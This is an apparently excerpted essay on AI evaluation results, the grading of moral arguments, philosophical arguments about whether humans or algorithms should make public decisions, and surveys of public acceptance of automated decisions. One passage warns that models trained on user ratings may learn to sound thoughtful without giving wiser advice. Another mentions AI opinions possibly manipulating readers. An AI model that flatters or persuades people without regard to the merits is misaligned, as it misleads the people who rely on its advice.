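In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite the CRUX test and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. The Remote Labor Index has risen rapidly, which seems to contradict them, but the two tests used different models and different kinds of work.

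| Test | Grader | Model | Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | People taking a client's view | Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 8.3% passed |
| Research papers (CRUX) | Authors of human papers on the same questions | Claude Opus 4.8 | August | Both rejected |
| Choosing experiments | Measured score | Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Designing AI tests | METR's staff | Claude Opus 5.5 | November | "Borderline above the bar" |
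| Freelance projects | People taking a client's view | Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 41.3% passed |

The model that wrote the rejected papers also failed more than nine in ten freelance projects, so the two results are consistent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests regularly with better models. Until they do, we can't tell from the higher scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on other tasks whether these models would still fail at research.

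Agents can manage a long and messy job if the goal is clear. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier CRUX test in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored login details. The goal was clear because anyone can check whether an app is in the store, whereas a researcher must use her own judgment to decide whether she has answered her question well enough.

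The CRUX test shows a gap at one date, but it would take results from at least two dates to show that the gap is growing. The available measures are also hard to compare. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold. At METR's recent pace, the length of checkable tasks that models can complete would have risen about twelvefold over the same period. These figures could suggest that the gap shrank, but a pass rate and a task length have no common unit, and other measures might suggest that it grew.

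Records of AI use inside companies give Kapoor and his co-authors better support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. The estimated length of task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. However, Naam compared real work with a projection, not with a second set of measurements.

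Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check might not have sped up as much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the organisation tried six recent models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A gap therefore remains even for the newest models, but it is less certain whether it is growing, because performance on open-ended work is also rising quickly.

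### Grading moral arguments

The graders of freelance work and research papers did not have to agree about right and wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers topics such as ethics and politics, where there is often neither an answer key nor an accepted method of finding the answer. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can often agree about the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. The dataset contains 951 critiques of written positions, which people rated for clarity, correctness, strength and how central a point each critique attacked. Six people rated critiques, but Emery Cooper rated almost all of them and the others rated far fewer.

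One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what she believes. Three raters gave this critique an overall score of 0.05 or less out of 1. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since her moral beliefs can be true only if people really ought to do what she thinks they should. The same raters gave it 0.95 or more. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the mistaken critique as strong.

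In September 2026, METR included this dataset in its tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Newsroom America reports that in November, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model that could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones would help people who disagree about values. The two bail judges could use it to discard fallacies on both sides. They might then agree that losing a job while in jail and being robbed by someone on release are both serious harms. But even if they rated every argument identically, they could still weigh these harms differently and so keep their different thresholds.

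### Advice that readers like

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, took moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times, and asked members of the American public to compare his advice with GPT-4o's. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

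Readers' approval doesn't prove that GPT-4o's advice is right, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for checking Appiah's column either. Readers trust him partly because his advice strikes them as wise. If that is a reason to listen to him, a similar reaction to GPT-4o's advice is some reason to listen to GPT-4o. Appiah's reputation has further support, however, because other philosophers have examined and criticised his published arguments, and they may find flaws that an approving reader would miss.

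The raters also did not have to live with the advice. A woman who follows advice to confront her sister may learn within a week that it was a mistake, but someone who rates that advice online never finds out. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so a model may get good at sounding thoughtful without giving wiser advice. Cooper and colleagues similarly warn that a more capable model can have worse judgment if its developers trained it harder to please users.

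### Statements of common ground

Ratings are better evidence when the graders are the people whose agreement is needed. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups in the United Kingdom who discussed social and political questions.

Members of a group first write down their opinions. A language model drafts several statements that might express common ground, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, much as an election combines votes, and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

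More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The lead is modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. But members' opinions moved closer together, and the successful statements included points from the minority while respecting the majority view.

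A statement of common ground succeeds if the group accepts it, so the members' approval is the right test, and no outside expert could overrule them. The study is therefore direct evidence that AI can help with disagreements about values, as well as with the facts behind them.

But people can accept a statement without settling their dispute. Residents who disagree about whether to open the library on Sundays or repair a road might all agree that the town should care about both leisure and safety. The town would still have money for only one project. A statement that the road should come first and the library next year would settle more, but fewer people might accept it.

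### When graders have different values

The three kinds of grade differ in what they show about contested values. A pass on the Remote Labor Index shows that the work served the client's values, whatever they were. Expert approval can show that a conclusion follows from the evidence or that an argument is sound, which both sides of a moral dispute have reason to care about. Readers' ratings of advice partly reflect the readers' own values but do not show that those values are right.

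Researchers handle disagreement among graders in several ways. Mazeika and colleagues take a majority vote. Cooper and colleagues have raters discuss large differences, and a rater who has overlooked something can add a revised score. Baig and colleagues also had researchers discuss their disagreements, then used only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

These methods make sense when a grader has made a mistake. If two graders notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a third misses it, the two should outvote her. But if she has noticed everything and cares about different things, outvoting her shows only that fewer graders share her priorities. Keeping only the confident judgments may also remove the hardest cases, much as the meta-analyses could include only questions with a recorded answer.

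An average can hide the same problem. Suppose 100 people read three pieces of advice for a woman whose father needs constant care, and score each one out of ten. Sixty of them think family comes first, and 40 think she is entitled to a life of her own.

| Advice | Family-first raters | Own-life raters | Average with a 60–40 split | Average with a 50–50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up your job and move in with him | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
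| Keep your job and pay for a carer | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Think it over and talk to him | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Advice to move in gets a higher average rating than advice to keep the job in the 60–40 sample and a lower one in the evenly split sample, although neither the advice nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Whoever recruited the raters has in effect decided which of the two rates higher. Advice that leaves the question open gets the highest average in both samples, so training a model to earn high ratings would teach it to give that answer. That may be good advice, but its rating is not evidence about what the woman owes her father.

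Researchers could report the two groups' ratings separately. The woman could then see that the advice to keep her job appeals mainly to people who put having a life of their own first, and decide whether she is one of them.

Progress on open-ended tasks does not by itself resolve conflicts over values, which are a separate obstacle. It is hard to specify what makes a good logo, but a client buying one for herself can say whether she likes it. The two judges disagree about the bail threshold even though it is a single number and easy to specify. An agent that passed every project in the Remote Labor Index could do a great deal of work whose goals nobody had fully written down, but it would still have no way of showing either judge that her threshold was wrong.

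More capable AI can still reduce some conflicts, as the new bullet did in Denver. An agent that could produce 200 good designs for a war memorial might find one that both the veterans and the bereaved families preferred to their original choices. But if every design pleased one group at the other's expense, the committee would still have to choose between the groups, however good the designs were.

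## Arguments that it matters who decides

Suppose the memorial committee deadlocked and a program picked a design that nearly everyone later admired. Some residents could still complain that nobody had given the program the right to choose. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered several arguments for taking such complaints seriously. Evidence about how well algorithms perform is much more relevant to some of these arguments than to others.

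### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what a government should do, but he denies that these people therefore have a right to rule. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he called this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, as Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*.

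Estlund's main example is religion. If knowing best were enough to justify authority, Catholics who were right about what the law should be could impose it on everyone who sincerely disagreed. Replacing the Catholics with economists, or presumably with an algorithm, doesn't improve the argument. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. He excludes views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race should rule others, but includes many that are mistaken.

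A long record of accurate forecasts might pass this test. Catholics and atheists can both compare an algorithm's forecasts with rearrest records, so neither has much reason to deny that it estimates *p* well. But the records don't show who is best at weighing a needless detention against a crime. Each of our two bail judges could reasonably reject the claim that an algorithm is better than she is at choosing between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.5.

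Estlund also thinks that human institutions owe some of their authority to accuracy. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a country could save money by tossing a coin instead of holding elections, since citizens would have equal influence if none of them had any. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer must not free a prisoner he believes is innocent. But it binds them partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. If juries convicted people at random, the jailer would have little reason to respect their verdicts.

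If better data confirmed that most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than a rule that released people at random, Estlund's own theory would give us a reason to doubt those judges' authority, but that would not give the algorithm the authority to decide instead.

Estlund's critics think he asks too much of experts. The economist Bryan Caplan answered him on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would defeat every plausible form of government, including democracy. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply that incompetence can disqualify people from power even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to it. Brennan's argument requires only evidence that the present decision-makers do badly,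 and the bail studies provide some. But someone must still have the right to choose an incompetent judge's replacement.

An elected legislature could choose to replace a human decision-maker with an algorithm. The algorithm's decisions would then be binding because the legislature voted for it, much as an unelected judge's decisions are binding because a law created her post. Estlund's argument is a strong objection to experts who appoint themselves, but it gives voters no reason to leave every decision to people.

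### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz ties authority much more closely to performance. In *The Problem of Authority*, he defends the "service conception", on which an authority is justified when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* states the central condition, that a person would act on her own reasons better if she tried to follow the authority's commands than if she did not. For example, a man with diabetes has reason to keep his blood sugar steady. If he does this better by following a program's instructions than by guessing, he should treat it as authoritative about doses.

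Raz thinks that an authority's instructions should replace a person's own judgment rather than count as one more opinion. To see why, suppose the man would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no choices right by himself, and the program would get 85 right. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the program is right in 15 more of the disagreements than he is. If he overrules it every time he disagrees, he gets only 70 right. He can do better than 85 only if he can pick out disagreements in which he is usually right, as a minority of bail judges apparently could.

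On this view, evidence that an algorithm is accurate counts directly in favour of letting it decide, but it must serve the reasons of the person who has to obey it. A judge whose legal task is to predict misconduct has a good reason to follow an accurate algorithm, but jailing a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble does not serve the defendant's own reasons. The defendant does have reason to support a fair system that protects other people, though its fairness depends on the level of risk at which people are jailed as well as on the forecasts.

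Another condition, which Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. An agency could meet this condition for forecasts by publishing how often they were right, but it has no such record for thresholds.

Raz also made an exception, called the independence condition, for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Even if a program arranged happier marriages than people arrange for themselves, it would have no authority to tell anyone whom to marry, and more evidence of happy marriages would not change that. Other evidence might help show which decisions the exception covers. If people who let a program pick their pension fund never miss making the choice, deciding this for themselves probably matters little to them.

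The exception protects people running their own lives, so it supports a patient's right to choose her treatment more strongly than a judge's right to set bail for a stranger. A judge can't justify a worse decision about someone else's freedom by saying she wanted to make it herself. The war memorial is harder to classify, but the exception might apply if a town, like a person, has an interest in deciding for itself how to remember its dead. Some of Raz's critics say he overlooked a special bond between a government and its people, and Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community could create one.

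### Reasons that people can contest

Someone who is refused a loan or a benefit may want to know why, so she can point out a mistake. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes an automated system that decided who should get a state-provided carer. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor who visited an amputee answered no. Any official who met the person would have seen that this answer was misleading, but the form had no space for an explanation.

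Barocas and his co-authors argue that machine learning usually replaces a bureaucracy, not one person's private thoughts. This is their answer to the objection that human officials are opaque too, since people often don't know why they decided as they did. Bureaucracies have rules, written reasons and appeals precisely because individual officials are biased and hard to read. They quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that nobody who requires officials to give reasons expects an accurate description of their thought processes.

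This is a good answer, because the applicant and a higher court can check whether a written reason justifies the decision, even if the official decided for a different reason. But it isn't a reason to prefer people to programs as such. The law could require a program to produce a reason for each decision, and a court could check that reason in the same way.

The chapter also uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. An official may apply rules inconsistently, or she may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Evidence that algorithms are consistent addresses only the first problem. Evidence that they are accurate can also show that a rule serves its purpose. If shoe colour did predict speed, the coach's rule would help the team win, but a fast runner rejected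 for the colour of her shoes would still deserve a better explanation.

The chance to appeal can also change which system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 60 of 1,000 applicants, and a program wrongly refuses 30. If appeals correct 40 of the officials' mistakes but nobody can appeal against the program, 20 wrong refusals remain under the officials and 30 under the program. A study that compared only the first decisions would have found the program more accurate. The agency could let people appeal against the program too, and the program might then do better than the officials.

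John Danaher asks for more than reasons and appeals. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but can't find anything without the algorithm's help. Danaher thinks that citizens must be able to examine the factors behind a government system's decisions, as well as know its general purpose. He doubts that they often will be able to, because companies keep their methods secret, programs learn rules that are hard to interpret, and each program depends on many others.

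Danaher grants that algorithms predict better than experts in some fields, and cites Meehl. He adds that they could help governments catch tax evaders and might reduce officials' bias against minorities. He therefore sees a trade-off between better results and public understanding. More evidence of accuracy strengthens the case that algorithms get better results, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the system reached them.

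*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes the argument. According to the paper, opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is true, the officials who use algorithms still have duties to the public. A minister who can't explain why a family lost its benefits has failed that family, whether a program or a careless clerk caused the loss.

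Researchers can test whether explanations help people contest decisions. They could put errors into some practice cases, show people the explanations, and count the errors people find. If people found more errors in a program's decisions than in an official's, the demand for reasons would be an argument for using the program.

### Attention to the individual case

Another objection is that an algorithm treats a person as one of a type. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, discusses "individual justice", the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this. He also recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and may itself be distributed unfairly. If only applicants with lawyers get a person to look at their files,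 human judgment adds to the advantages those applicants already have.

An American court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin on eight trips, although officers had caught him with the drug only once. To estimate the total amount, prosecutors used records of what other smugglers had carried through the same airport. An appeals court rejected the estimate because the figures described drug trafficking in general and not what Shonubi had done. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that more personalised statistics would not meet this kind of objection, because they would still describe other people's behaviour, however closely they matched a defendant's age and history.

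Jorgensen reports that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it unjust to detain someone because of a prediction based on other people's behavior, however accurate the prediction was. But human judges make such predictions too. A judge who thinks "men like this usually come back" is relying on a rough statistic that nobody has checked. If Dworkin was right, his objection applies to her as well, and courts should stop detaining people on the basis of predictions, whether a judge or an algorithm makes them.

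Jorgensen's own view allows some predictions. People must be able to know which facts will count against them and to avoid those facts by their own choices, and any burdens they can't avoid must be fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She concludes that most current uses of algorithms in bail decisions fail these conditions, though predicting white-collar crime might meet them. Virginia's sentencing score would also have trouble meeting them, because it counts youth against people and nobody can choose to be older. Removing age would probably make the score less accurate. Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* builds on Jorgensen's work and argues that no reform aimed at fairness can make predictive punishment compatible with the right to be treated as an individual.

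Evidence can test the more practical claim that human judges pay attention to the individual. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, many bail hearings took only minutes, but the more accurate judges seem to have noticed things about defendants that the algorithm ignored. So requiring a human to decide doesn't guarantee individual attention, though some judges do provide it.

A language model can now read a letter about a defendant's sick parent, which older risk scores could not. Binns may still be right that reading the letter isn't the same as judging the case on its merits. But if the model has all the facts and responds sensibly to them, anyone who agrees with Binns has to explain what is still missing.

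### Taking moral conclusions on trust

Most people will follow a phone's directions to a restaurant without understanding the route. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the same way. Many people would feel uneasy about relying only on the app to conclude that eating meat is wrong. This is puzzling if moral questions have correct answers. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, quoted in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, points out that some people should then be better than others at finding those answers, and that trusting them should seem no stranger than trusting a geographer.

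Howell distinguishes several kinds of deference that apply to the bail judges. A judge who accepts an algorithm's estimate of *p* defers about a fact, which is usually harmless. If she enters her own values into a program and uses it to apply them to a complicated case, she is relying on it to work out what those values imply. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, especially if the judge doesn't know how the program reached its answer. Howell is most troubled by a judge who changes her threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 only because of the program's output, since she is then taking a basic value on trust.

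One explanation for the unease is that nobody can check a moral adviser's record without already knowing the right answers. Howell replies that someone can test an adviser on questions she understands and then trust it on others, and that people routinely trust scientists without checking their records themselves. This reply is fair, but it is weaker when the harder questions involve different disagreements from the easy ones. Both bail judges could confirm that a program condemns torturing people for fun, but neither would learn from this whether its threshold was right.

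Howell thinks the unease about deferring to the app would remain even if it were reliable, because needing to defer shows that a person lacks something. But he accepts that young children and sociopaths should often defer, and that other people should defer in emergencies. He even allows that the risk of doing wrong might almost always outweigh the value of reaching a moral conclusion for oneself.

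That concession matters for public decisions because the person harmed by a mistake is usually not the one who makes it. If a judge sends someone to prison for a year too long, the judge's growth as a moral thinker does not make up for the prisoner's lost year. The argument about deference is a good reason for people to think through their own lives, but a weak justification for a court to make worse decisions. It also applies only when the judge takes the conclusion on trust. On Howell's definition, a judge who reads a program's argument and comes to see for herself why it is right has not deferred.

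### Cases that require a choice of values

Eric Alston and William Lehr defend human judges on different grounds. In September 2026, Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) published the abstract of a paper in which they argue that some cases force a judge to settle contested values in the course of deciding. They identify three sources of difficulty:

- **Novelty.** The law did not anticipate the situation. For example, a court might be the first to decide whether flying a camera drone over a garden counts as trespass.
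- **Imprecision.** Everyone may agree that a shop left a spill on the floor for 40 minutes, and still disagree about whether that was reasonable.
- **Incommensurability.** The interests have no common measure, as when a newspaper's freedom to publish conflicts with a witness's privacy. Such cases resemble the choice between the library and the road, which no single score could represent.

Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can weigh evidence only against values that someone has fixed in advance, whereas a hard case is about what those values should be. They say this will remain true however capable AI becomes. But they accept that AI can help with routine cases and limit bias and noise more generally.

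Their conclusion combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about who should make political choices. The first looks doubtful. Nobody writes out a list of weights before a language model answers a question, and a model can propose a rule for drones and defend it. Human judges also decide cases using values they acquired long before. If experienced lawyers compared proposals without knowing who wrote them, and found the AI's as good as the judges', it would be hard to maintain that AI can't handle such cases.

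When a court decides how much privacy is worth, it makes a political choice that affects people far beyond the case. Those people may want the choice made by someone they can criticise and eventually replace. Alston and Lehr warn that using AI in these cases moves the choice from the courtroom to whoever designs and governs the system. Tests of the AI's legal ability can't show that its designers should have that power, so this objection applies however capable the AI is.

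### Volokh's persuasion test

The American law professor Eugene Volokh would judge an AI by the quality of its work. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest in which an AI and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, who don't know which opinions came from the AI, then reports which ones persuade them. If the AI does at least as well as the average judge, Volokh thinks courts should in principle accept it, provided that nobody can easily hack it. He doesn't require it to match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him as saying that it is hard to justify preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

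Volokh chose persuasion as the test because people disagree about which legal answers are correct, and because lawyers already win ordinary lawsuits by persuading the judge. He answers the worry that an AI might manipulate its readers by saying that the panel would consist of retired judges with decades of practice at resisting clever lawyers. He treats fact-finding as a separate task that needs a different test.

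Persuasiveness is an uncertain guide to which side should win, though the contest would be a fair way to compare legal reasoning. Volokh suggests that an AI could write the best opinion for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive. Suppose its opinion for a tenant persuades 70 of 100 readers, and its opinion for the landlord persuades 65 of another 100. Each opinion would have persuaded most of its readers, but the AI would choose the tenant because of a five-point difference that might come from the writing. This concern is plausible, because Suttle and Lillis found that more skilful AI advocates won more often even when sides were assigned by lot.

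The result also depends on the panel's values. Law students decided the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran used much as GPT-4o did, so a panel of students might have preferred the model's opinion to those of the federal judges. A panel that cared more about mercy might have preferred a different AI. The test can show that an opinion is well reasoned and that the panel agrees with it, but someone still has to choose the panel.

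Volokh recognises that courts could not simply appoint an AI that won his test, since the change would probably require amendments to the federal and state constitutions. Winning would therefore be a reason to give the AI authority, but the public would still have to grant it. This is compatible with Estlund's view that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others.

### What could answer each argument

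Keeping decisions for people has a downside that supporters of human judgment sometimes overlook. If the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues is right, New York judges could have ordered about 83,000 fewer detentions over five years without more missed court dates. Anyone who thinks judges should have decided anyway owes those defendants a good reason. Volokh adds that AI judges would be quicker and cheaper, which matters most to people who can't afford a long case.

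The arguments differ in what could answer them, and some have parts that need different answers.

| Argument for a human decision-maker | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Human institutions deserve obedience because they tend to be right | Evidence that an algorithm is more accurate, or that people do no better than chance |
| Following an algorithm would not help people act on their own reasons | Evidence of accuracy, where the outcome can be checked |
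| AI cannot handle new or imprecise cases | Blind comparisons with human judges |
| Nobody can check a moral adviser | A good record on agreed questions, but only in part |
| People cannot see or challenge the reasons for a decision | Better explanations and a working appeal |
| A program misses unusual facts about a person | A chance to submit those facts, and an appeal |
| Knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule | No evidence of performance, though a vote or consent might |
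| Some choices are people's own to make | No evidence of performance |
| Detaining people on a prediction denies them respect | No evidence of performance, but the argument also applies to human predictions |
| Contested public values should be settled by people whom the public can replace | No evidence of performance |

An argument about who should decide may be weak or outweighed even if evidence about performance can't answer it. For example, the argument that judges should settle contested values because voters can replace them is weaker where judges serve for life. People can also sometimes give up the right that an argument protects. A patient who doesn't want to choose her own treatment can ask her doctors to follow a program's recommendation. A defendant facing detention has no such choice, so the court needs another justification for using a program to decide his case.

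## Public opinion and law on keeping a human decision-maker

Researchers have asked thousands of people whether they would accept decisions from a machine. Most of the surveys describe an imaginary decision, vary who or what makes it, and ask how acceptable or fair that seems. The answers show whether people see a decision-maker as legitimate. Laws on automated decisions sometimes match public opinion, but the limits they set are often based on other reasons.

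### Parole boards, surgeons and computers

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported experiments with online participants in the United States and Canada. In one, 241 people read about parole decisions made by either a state committee or a supercomputer, then rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. The committee averaged 3.42 and the computer 1.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Participants also read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which may have widened the gap because a computer seems badly suited to judging either.

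The aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well. Other participants read about an injured child who would probably be paralysed without an operation that carried a 5 per cent risk of killing him. Nobody could reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer decided to operate. When the operation succeeded, participants gave the doctor an average rating of 3.43 and the computer 2.71.

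Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. But participants found the computer hardly more acceptable when it spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions. They were happier for it to advise than to decide. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor advised by the computer to decide about the operation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and four wanted the computer to decide.

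In another experiment, participants saw success rates for the doctor and the computer. When both rates were 75 per cent, only 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 per cent chose the computer. The computer's advantage mattered much less to people who rated only one decision-maker, even though they knew that doctors averaged 75 per cent. Their ratings were 2.63 for the 95 per cent computer and 2.94 for the 75 per cent doctor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

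A stated advantage can therefore change people's minds about a life-and-death decision, at least when they compare the options directly. But the experiment described success as something countable. Whether to risk a child's life to prevent paralysis depends on how bad each result would be, and participants who saw "95 per cent" did not have to think about that. Bigman and Gray also didn't test a non-moral decision for comparison, so their results can't show whether accuracy persuades people less when a decision is moral.

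### When people accept an algorithm

People are more relaxed about algorithms making everyday decisions. For *Worse Than Human?* (2021), Bambauer and Risch surveyed 3,971 Americans. Each was asked to imagine a decision about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a fine for rolling through a stop sign. The survey assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, described how the two compared, and offered a chance to switch.

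When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65 per cent chose the human, but when the algorithm was faster or cheaper, 65 per cent chose the algorithm. When one made many errors and the other few, at least 74 per cent chose the more accurate one. At the same price, 17 per cent chose an error-prone algorithm over an accurate human, but 34 per cent did so when the algorithm offered a better deal, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300. The savings were hypothetical, so people might choose differently with real money.

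Overall, 58 per cent chose the algorithm for the loan and 44 per cent for the traffic fine. People chose it about as often for the loan as for the gift card, although Bambauer and Risch think that people want a human more as the stakes rise. The researchers suggest that the loan may have seemed less subjective. That is plausible, since a lender mainly wants to know who will repay, while a driver who almost stopped may hope that a judge will let her off.

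Larger reviews also suggest that accuracy persuades people only in some settings. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales is one example, according to MIT Sloan. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. A separate analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a smaller average aversion of 0.21, which varied with the setting and the label researchers gave the AI.

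This is the best evidence that a reputation for accuracy does less to make people accept AI in decisions about individuals. It is indirect, because wanting personal treatment is different from disagreeing about values. A patient may want a doctor's full attention even if the only question is whether a drug will work. Subjective questions also don't always make people averse to algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, but the participants only judged answers and did not have to submit to a decision.

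Some resistance to AI seems to have little to do with its performance. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations in a Harvard study described in Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* Respondents accepted automating about 30 per cent of the occupations with today's AI, and 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than people. According to Victoria University of Wellington's summary of the study, a narrow group of occupations stayed off-limits however well AI performed, because people found automating them morally repugnant. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly found that most participants did not oppose four uses of AI, but that most opponents would not change their minds if the AI proved beneficial.

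People may not know what would change their minds until they face the choice. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a more precise test with about 1,500 Americans. Participants consider AI judges or autonomous weapons that are 1 per cent better than the human system, then 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent better. For those who still refuse, the improvement rises to as much as 100 per cent. The measures include performance, equal treatment and cost, so the test could separate people who want stronger evidence from people whom no evidence would persuade.

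### The values people expect a machine to have

Some people may object to a machine because they expect it to apply the wrong values. In *The computer judge*, English, Denison and Friedman (2021) told participants about a bus that had killed a woman's dog. The evidence was either that one company owned 85 per cent of the local buses or that a witness who was right 85 per cent of the time had blamed that company. On a seven-point scale, participants rated a computer judge's likelihood of finding against the company at 5.30, a human judge's at 4.61 and their own at 4.36. They expected the computer to need less proof, as would a juror who thought wrongful convictions did little harm.

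Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an act by its total consequences, and distrusted utilitarian advisers. If such expectations explain much of the aversion, people might accept a machine once they see that it requires as much proof as a human judge, or that it won't sacrifice one person to help several. Greater accuracy would not reassure them on either point.

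People are also more willing to let AI check whether someone has followed moral standards than to let it make the moral decision. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that preference for AI was about a third of a standard deviation higher for checking than for decision-making. Participants in the checking group more often mentioned that AI lacks ulterior motives (35 per cent, against 18 per cent in the decision-making group) and less often mentioned that moral situations are unique (33 per cent, against 52 per cent). The difference between checking and deciding is close to that between applying values and choosing them, though the difference in preference was modest.

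### Acceptance is not a right to decide

Public officials may care more about whether people consider a procedure fair than about whether people like AI. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) described three public decisions to 1,598 Americans: where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each person read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

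| Procedure | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| An official always does a full analysis and also sees the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| An official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An official usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can overrule it | 4.64 |

The differences are small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of 4. Respondents considered the algorithm about as accurate as the official, so doubts about its accuracy do not explain why they rated the last procedure lowest. Beliefs about accuracy partly explain why they liked the first one best.

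Respondents saw no significant difference in fairness between an official who does all the work and one who usually follows the algorithm. A government could therefore keep an official for appearances and lose little public approval. But an applicant with an unusual problem gains little from an official who rarely examines cases.

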